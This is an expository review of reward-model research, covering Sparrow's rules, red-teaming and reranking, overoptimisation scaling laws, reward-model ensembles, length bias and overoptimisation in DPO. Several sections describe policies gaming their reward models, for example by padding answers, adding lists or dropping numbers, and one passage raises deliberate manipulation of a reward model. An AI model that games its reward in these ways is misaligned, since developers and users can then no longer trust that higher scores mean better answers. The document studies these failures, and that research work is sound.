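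Nakano and colleagues also warned that their method rewards references that labellers find convincing, even if the evidence is one-sided. A more capable model could become better at selecting such references. They suggested training models to find evidence for and against a claim.

### Choosing the best reply and breaking a named rule

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and a prompt containing an example of a good conversation. Sparrow answers factual and follow-up questions, and can show an extract of up to 500 characters from a web page beside its reply.

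In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies. Most comparisons had four options, typically two with evidence and two without. The choice therefore showed both which reply was better and whether the reply needed evidence. Raters also marked whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with evidence, whether the evidence supported it. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. The model also wrote the user's messages, and raters chose among those in the same way.

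In the other task, a form of red-teaming, the researchers showed each participant one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The participant then rated Sparrow on a five-point scale from "definitely" breaking the rule to "definitely" following it. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations.

Sparrow had 23 rules. Some concerned helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and others covered false claims, such as pretending to have a body. The researchers based the rules on harmful language on potential problems described in earlier studies, because their starting model rarely produced such language unless someone provoked it. A legal expert at DeepMind helped with the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

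The table shows how often raters judged that Sparrow had broken some of the rules in the data for the rule model.

| Rule | Ratings | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Don't claim to have feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% |
| Don't pretend to be human | 2,476 | 33% |
| Don't give medical advice | 1,168 | 19% |
| Don't give financial advice | 1,013 | 16% |
| Don't use stereotypes | 546 | 14% |
| Don't make threats | 517 | 9% |
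| Don't give specific legal advice | 1,022 | 8% |

These rates don't show which rules were hardest for the finished system to follow, because the conversations came from many versions of the model. To protect raters, the researchers collected less data on rules about more harmful content and let raters skip any topic. In 2.3% of 533 surveys, participants in the red-teaming task said it had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language.

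The raters were native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on examples and had to pass comprehension checks. When choosing the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would give 33%, so this figure isn't directly comparable with agreement rates for two options.

Even the researchers could disagree about a single reply. A user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, and Sparrow later remarked that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that Sparrow had not, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that the remark did not make clear that Sparrow has no gender.

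### The preference model and the rule model

DeepMind trained two types of reward model, both starting from Chinchilla. The preference model learned from about 50,000 new comparisons and 23,000 from the GopherCite project. It gives each reply a score r, and the probability that raters choose reply b is

P(b) = exp(r_b) / Σ exp(r_i)

where the sum covers all the replies in the comparison. With two replies, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

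The researchers added a distractor, a random reply from elsewhere in the data, to every comparison. The distractor is usually off topic, so the model learns to give off-topic replies low scores. Without distractors, the model might get little practice at judging relevance, because the real candidates all respond to the same conversation. Baidu had used random replies similarly for Diamante.

An additional loss trained the model to predict whether a reply with evidence was supported and plausible. Raters could also mark every reply in a comparison as bad, and training then treated the comparison as if an imaginary reply with a score of 0 had won. For example, if two bad replies have scores of 1 and 0, the model gives the imaginary reply a 21% chance of winning, and the loss is 1.55. If the two scores fall to −2 and −3, the chance rises to 84% and the loss drops to 0.17.

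This partly fixes the zero point of the scale, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. A negative score is meaningful by itself, because the model has learned to give negative scores to replies that raters rejected altogether.

The rule model takes as input a conversation followed by a question asking whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, with the rule written out in full. It is trained to answer "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score for that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules. It also accepts new rules, although its answers may be less accurate for rules missing from its training data.

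Because the conversation comes before the rule, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule. Checking 23 rules therefore takes much less computation than running the model 23 times.

### Reranking with a geometric mean

Before replying to a user, Sparrow generates eight candidates. Four use no evidence. For the other four, it writes two search queries, takes two results from each and writes one reply per result. It then shows the user the candidate with the highest value of

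score = σ(R − A) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where R is the preference score, A is the average preference score on a set of validation data, σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's loss, and pᵢ is the probability that the reply follows rule i. The first part can be read as the chance that raters would prefer the reply to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

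Suppose a reply certainly follows 22 of the rules but has only a 10% chance of following the remaining one. The product of the rule scores is 0.1, but the geometric mean is 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90, so the likely violation lowers the score by only about a tenth. Even a slight preference can outweigh that. If a safe reply has an average preference score, which makes the first part of its score 0.5, the rule-breaking reply needs a preference score just 0.21 higher to match it. At that difference, raters would choose the rule-breaking reply over the safe one about 55% of the time.

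If the formula used the plain product, the rule-breaking reply could never score above 0.1 and would rank below the safe reply, which scores 0.5. Taking the root doesn't change how the rule scores alone would rank the replies, but it makes them count for much less relative to preference. The effect grows with the number of rules, and with 100 rules the same violation would lower the score by only 2%. Adding rules without changing the formula therefore weakens each existing rule.

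The geometric mean works better than the plain product when the rule model's predictions are slightly uncertain for every rule. If each of the 23 rules has a score of 0.95, the plain product is 0.31, which is low for an ordinary reply, while the geometric mean is 0.95. But the geometric mean also reduces the effect of a single serious problem, and it gives the rule against threats no more weight than the rule against repetition.

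### Training on its own conversations

Choosing among eight replies takes more computation per answer, so Glaese and colleagues also used the reward models to train the policy. They began with supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had preferred and on replies from the red-teaming data that were good and broke no rule.

Sparrow's reinforcement learning used A2C (advantage actor-critic) with a KL penalty. Like PPO, A2C relies on a value function, but it lacks PPO's limit on how much a probability can usefully change in one round.

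Anthropic had trained its policies to continue conversations collected earlier. Sparrow also trained on conversations with itself, generating the user's messages, the search queries and the replies. Training began with questions from ELI5, parts of human conversations, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. If a new message scored above a minimum, the software added the extended conversation, up to 12 messages long, to the training pool. As the policy changed, it could train on conversations that contained its current style of reply.

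The reward still covered one message at a time. The preference model scored even search queries independently of the replies Sparrow would write from the results.

The reward for a reply was

reward = preference score + average rule score − length penalty − format penalty

The researchers normalised the preference and rule scores before adding them, subtracting a running average from each and dividing by a running standard deviation. A rule score lies between 0 and 1, while a preference score has no fixed limits, so without normalisation the scores with the wider range could dominate the training. Normalisation also made the penalty for a violation depend on how much the scores varied at that point in training, whereas the penalty in the reranking formula is fixed.

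Keeping several models of Chinchilla's size in memory was difficult, so the researchers froze the first 64 of its 80 layers and shared them across all the models. Each model then needed only its own final 16 layers. Five models would take 144 layers instead of 400.

Because the labels were separate, the researchers could also test the effect of each reward. They trained several policies directly from Chinchilla, without evidence or reranking. When the reward came only from the preference model, people liked the replies much more than those of the original prompted model, but the policy broke the rules more often. Adding the rule rewards reduced the violations, as did training on hostile conversations. Combining the two led to the fewest violations, and people still clearly preferred the replies to the original model's.

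This is the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had found. One likely cause is that many raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rule tasks, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing.

### How often the evidence supported the answer

In Sparrow's best-known result, when it gave evidence for an answer to a factual question, the answer was plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), overstated this result by applying the figure to factual questions in general. Sparrow gave evidence 84% of the time when raters thought it necessary, and multiplying the two rates gives about 66%.

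| Version | Gave evidence when needed | Supported and plausible, if it gave evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, always searching | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Prompted model, best of 8 | 88% | 71% | 62% |
| Supervised model, one reply | 84% | 57% | 48% |
| Supervised model, best of 8 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 87% | 68% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 84% | 78% | 66% |

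The first two columns of percentages are DeepMind's results, and the last column is the product of those two. Best-of-8 sampling made a large difference to the supervised model. With the same sampling, adding reinforcement learning changed the results so little that the change could be due to chance.

The combined figure makes Sparrow look slightly worse than it was, because leaving out evidence was sometimes right. In about half the cases where raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, they decided after reading the reply that it wasn't needed. In some other cases, Sparrow had correctly declined to give medical advice.

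A supported answer can still be wrong, so some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. They judged around 80% of its answers true or mostly true. However, they were assessing their own system, and the people asking had not been trying to find questions it would get wrong. Participants called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the prompted model without search.

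Sparrow could also answer questions with supporting evidence, as GopherCite did, using a much smaller model. On 121 ELI5 questions, Sparrow's evidence supported its answers 54% of the time, compared with 59% for GopherCite, a difference well within the margin of error. People preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

### Preference rates and broken rules

To measure how much people liked the replies, the researchers used 200 opening questions, half from ELI5 and half from conversations with Sparrow. Raters chose among a reply from the model being tested and replies from two prompted models, one that always searched and one that never did. The researchers used three options because, with two, a rater might choose whichever reply had evidence. A model no better than the other two would win about a third of the time. The model that combined reinforcement learning with best-of-8 sampling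 had the best results, both in this test and when people tried to make it break the rules.

Participants in the red-teaming test got this version to break their assigned rule in 8% of conversations. DeepMind said the original prompted model broke rules about three times as often. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules and counted only violations of the assigned rule, so a conversation in which Sparrow broke a different rule could still count as a success for Sparrow. Participants also judged their own conversations, which makes the result less reliable than an independent review.

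The average also doesn't show that training failed to help with five rules: those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that they had collected too little data on these rules. That explanation fits the first three rules, which had 500 to 600 ratings each, better than the two on advice, which had more than 1,000 each. For medical questions, the evidence Sparrow cited may have contributed to the problem. Sparrow often found convincing web pages with medical information, and a reply that quoted one could look helpful and well supported while breaking the rule.

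Sparrow did about as well as the prompted model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so that test showed no sign of an alignment tax. Sparrow did better than the prompted model on TruthfulQA, but only in the multiple-choice version, which Evans and colleagues later found to be flawed.

### Specific rules against a general one

Glaese and colleagues tested whether separate rules were worth the extra work compared with a single instruction to avoid harm. They collected 1,078 conversations with prompted models. Half the participants tried to get the model to break one specific rule, while the others tried to get it to say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules.

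People were more likely to elicit a particular kind of violation when they were told to look for it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people seem to consider harmful even when they see it listed. Developers can therefore use specific rules to fill gaps in their data.

Raters also agreed more when they judged specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules about harm and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

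The reward models showed a similar difference. The researchers trained the rule model on 70% of the 538 conversations about specific rules, and trained an ordinary classifier on the same data to predict whether a conversation broke any rule at all. If one conversation broke a rule and another didn't, the rule model gave the first a higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%, so the rule model did better with half the data than the classifier did with all of it.

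Some of that advantage may come from the models' design. The rule model answered a question in words, as language models are trained to do, while the classifier used a new output layer that had to learn from a few hundred conversations. The experiment changed both the models' design and the use of written rules, so it can't separate their effects.

The general instruction still helped find problems that no rule covered. At least 19 of the 566 conversations collected with it contained such a problem, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

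With specific rules, developers can also see which standard a reply failed to meet. They can later give one rule more weight, or change how two rules interact, without asking people to label the data again. Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, and its comparisons did not record the reasons for each choice. However, a system like Sparrow can enforce bad rules as easily as good ones, and the DeepMind team had chosen Sparrow's rules with only a small group of experts. They wanted users and affected groups to have a say in later versions.

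### Biases that no single reply reveals

A rule can only catch a problem that is visible in one conversation. For example, Sparrow might never say that women make poor scientists but still rarely mention women when asked about famous scientists. The researchers called this a distributional harm because it appears only across many answers.

The researchers tested for bias with questions that have one answer matching a stereotype and another contradicting it. A score of 0 means the model favours neither answer, and 1 means it always follows the stereotype. On Winogender, a set of sentences about gender and occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

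BBQ, another test, includes questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "I don't know". Here the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and it increased in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. The score for these questions is

bias = share of questions answered wrongly × lean towards stereotypes among the wrong answers

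Reinforcement learning made Sparrow much less likely to say "I don't know", and its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%. It became more biased on this test mainly because it guessed more often. Its errors nearly tripled, from 13% to 35% of answers, while its bias score only doubled, so the wrong answers probably leaned less towards stereotypes than before, although the averages are too rough to be sure.

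Neither the preference model nor the rules strongly discouraged Sparrow from guessing. Raters who want an answer may prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", and a guess about one person in one conversation doesn't necessarily break the rule against stereotypes.

### Written criteria after Sparrow

Glaese and colleagues expected the rule model to need changes before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules. It also needed people to produce thousands of rule violations to train it. Later developers reduced this work by asking a general language model to check answers against written criteria, an approach that Anthropic's Constitutional AI had helped establish.

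OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards for safety training in 2024. A language model checks simple statements about an answer, such as whether a refusal is judgemental, and the system combines the results with a reward for helpfulness. OpenAI fits the weight of each statement to example answers, so the method doesn't assume, as Sparrow did, that every rule matters equally. In OpenAI's own tests, it balanced safety and usefulness better than the company's human-feedback baseline.

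In 2025, researchers extended written criteria beyond safety with rubric rewards, which use a separate checklist for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to mention a specific warning sign and avoid recommending a certain drug. In early tests on medical questions, training with rubrics worked better than training with a single overall score from a language model. A policy can still learn to satisfy each item without improving the overall answer, particularly if the checklist omits something important.

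## How far a reward model can be optimised, October 2022 and after

Stiennon and colleagues had seen overoptimisation in summaries, and Anthropic's split-data test had shown signs of it in dialogue. But developers still had no formula for predicting how far they could optimise a policy before its answers got worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI looked for a scaling law for what happens when a reward model is optimised too far. They treated the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

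### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how quality rises and then falls would take a very large number of human labels, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

The policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones barely beat guessing, so the researchers left them out.)

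They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score throughout. The gold score, which developers in a real project do not see, rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

The researchers measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fitted the results:

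best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. (Earlier formulas used β for the coefficient of the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.) Quality rises faster with a larger α and starts to fall sooner with a larger β.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

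If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The best-of-n formula for KL divergence then gives an n of about 1,400.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
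| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Choosing from 64 answers gives 92% of the best possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 gives hardly more with nearly a thousand times the computation. The gold score would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With constants like these, a developer using best-of-n sampling would run out of computing power long before the answers became worse than the starting policy's. PPO has no such limit, since it can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues.

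Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because a curve with two adjustable constants can match many shapes. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well, but the researchers had chosen its form after seeing the later data. This formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. A version without that defect made worse predictions far from that point.

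### Why nats don't compare across methods

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same gain or the same degree of overoptimisation. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step builds on earlier changes to the policy, so without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of these changes add to the divergence without affecting either the gold score or the proxy score.

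The KL divergence therefore tracks the progress of a single method well, but it is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. On that plot, PPO started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score. There had been signs of the same problem in WebGPT, where the PPO policy had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-64 sampling but people liked its answers less.

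### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. With PPO, one value of α fitted every proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest fall in β moves it a long way. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the peak occurs at 2.7 times the value of d, or 7.4 times the KL divergence in nats.

More comparisons helped too, but only above a minimum. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were scarcely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons again barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and after one pass through 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do better than chance, though the researchers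 said that this contradicted other results at OpenAI and might be peculiar to their set-up.

Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores, although the more capable policy might have been expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The comparison covered only these two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

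The KL penalty protected against over-optimisation only in the way that stopping training early would. A policy trained with the penalty stopped moving at some distance from its start, where its gold score was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which only widened the gap between the apparent and the true gain. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. It is compatible with OpenAI's earlier experience that labellers disliked InstructGPT models trained without a penalty, since an unpenalised run of fixed length can continue past its peak gold score.

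Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, as Anthropic had done every week, should help more. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

On these assumptions, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high as with one reward model. This relationship can't hold indefinitely, because the formula fails for very short distances. The researchers did not test it by experiment.

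### Why noise alone can't explain the decline

The simplest version of Goodhart's law is regressional. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Among answers to which the proxy gives the score c, the average gold score is

c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the true quality, the expected gold score is half the proxy score. Answers with a proxy score of 4 then have an average gold score of 2, and answers with a proxy score of 8 average 4. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score because optimisation partly selects answers whose errors happen to raise their proxy score. Since the expected gold score still rises steadily with the proxy score, regressional Goodhart can explain a disappointing gain but not a decline.

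Gao and colleagues had observed a decline, so either the errors were not of this well-behaved kind or something else was causing it. Very large errors could cause a decline, because if a few poor answers get enormous scores by accident, they will make up most of the top of the ranking.

The researchers attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. They linked extremal Goodhart to β and regressional Goodhart to α, which would explain why β fell as reward models became larger and more robust. This link is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately.

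In causal Goodhart, a correlation can mislead even when the answers are familiar. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart. The models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for systems that were.

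### What the gold model leaves out

The experiment uses the gold model's scores, rather than human judgements, as the measure of true quality, so the gold model's mistakes count as true quality too. One published example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the selected answer was a sponge, which is correct. With 100 to 1,000, it was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge (0.55 compared with 0.48).

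The experiment therefore measures only the errors a reward model makes in imitating its labeller. People also make errors, and a policy can exploit these even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. With people as judges, true quality could start to fall earlier than it does in these curves.

The labels also contained no noise, because the gold model always chose the answer with the higher score, however small the difference. People often disagree. The gold and proxy models were all built from GPT-3, so they may have shared weaknesses that the experiment couldn't reveal. The researchers reported similar-looking curves with WebGPT's data, but left other set-ups to later work.

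### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one of them should not get high scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea with publicly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but also ran it with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

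They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows how each would rank two invented answers.

| Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging the models' scores gives the higher rating to the answer that one model has probably overrated, while taking the lowest score or penalising variance gives it to the answer on which the models agree.

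In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, these two cautious rules prevented any visible overoptimisation, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. All three gave better final results than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which also limited the improvement.

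Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion at Google. They used human comparisons, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. To vary the reward models more thoroughly, they pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

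Within each group, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the helpfulness data, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Yet two models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The models had learned from the comparisons to judge familiar pairs similarly, but they could still differ on the unusual answers that rank highest.

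Ensembles of reward models with different pre-training worked best. On summaries, best-of-n sampling with such an ensemble beat the supervised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. These rates may be too high, because a larger reward model trained on the same human data judged the outputs. The researchers saw more overoptimisation when they used a general language model as the judge instead. The results also suggest that Anthropic's split-data test understated overoptimisation, because its two reward models shared their pre-training.

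Taking the lowest or median score from several reward models makes sense only if their scores have the same zero point for a given prompt, and training on ordinary comparisons doesn't set one. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

No ensemble corrected the mistakes that all its members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. Disagreement between members is a useful signal for borderline cases, but it did not reveal these problems because the members agreed.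 Far from the training data, all the models can extrapolate the same pattern and make the same error.

This may explain why the two studies differ. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a habit that the gold model also overrated would have counted as an improvement, so the test could not detect it.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with PPO and found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several other designs, such as averaging the parameters of differently trained reward models, which leaves only one model to run. These methods save computation, but ensemble members that share more of the network have less room to differ.

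### Answer length as a shortcut

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three kinds of data: WebGPT's human comparisons, votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. The answers became longer in all three cases.

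To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift to longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only on how close it was to a target length.

| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of PPO | Win rate with length as the only reward |
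|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Generated conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are measured against the supervised model. The formula, which contains no information about what people like, matched the learned reward model almost exactly.

Language models judged these contests and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, the conversational replies averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty was responsible, because it discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers in more natural ways, such as adding description. Without the penalty,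 the win rate fell to 51%.

People preferred longer answers only slightly. In WebGPT's data, always choosing the longer answer matches the label 55.7% of the time. The reward model matched it 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little beyond that rule. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's predictions were uncertain for most comparisons, and that its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to detect in every example, while judging accuracy or relevance requires understanding the text. The reward model favoured length more strongly than people did, and PPO amplified that preference further.

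The researchers tried to remove the bias by balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on the Stack Exchange data, where answers became shorter than the supervised model's and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT's data, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. In the generated conversations, the reward still depended strongly on length after balancing. None of the other remedies, which included a stronger KL penalty and a deduction for length, worked on all three datasets.

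These results come from fairly small models, and WebGPT's questions are hard to judge, so human feedback may have taught the 2022 systems more than to write longer answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries after an adjustment for length. But Singhal and colleagues showed that a higher reward and a higher win rate aren't enough to show that answers have improved in other ways. In 2026, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, still described length bias as common in reward models. It proposed training on artificial pairs of answers designed to separate the quality of the content from the number of words.

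### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summaries with three such methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell.

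With weak limits on the KL divergence, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The policy's accuracy at predicting which summary people had preferred was not a useful sign of this decline, because it was almost unrelated to the win rate among models of the same size.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their formula for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), would have fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

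The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so this result may repeat Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, and only seem to contradict their finding that the size of the policy matters little.

Rafailov and colleagues traced part of the problem to the fact that comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy should give to answers nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The training loss is lowest when the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that divides its answers equally between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives C, which has no labels.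 In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences missing from the data.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but they had no clean law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

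√min(log M, K)

The reasoning assumes, as a simplification, that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within the budget K can then gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The data impose a separate limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the policy can at best choose from about 2pM answers with known merits. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

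The lower of the budget and log M limits the result. A budget much below log M leaves information in the comparisons unused, while one much above it lets the policy move further than the comparisons can guide it. Doubling the data justifies a budget only 0.7 nats larger, which is the same as doubling n in best-of-n sampling. The returns also diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

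Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the exact form is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it did slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The researchers increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more varied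 prompts, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

Aouad and colleagues did not test the law with human judges or by training a policy. Their alternative to best-of-n sampling only reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. This matters for applying the law to PPO, which needs far more KL divergence for the same gain. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, and Anthropic's 2022 policies could move several times that many nats. Much of that distance may have had little to do with the reward, so it doesn't prove that the policies went too far.

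## ChatGPT's release and the discovery of sycophancy, late 2022 and after

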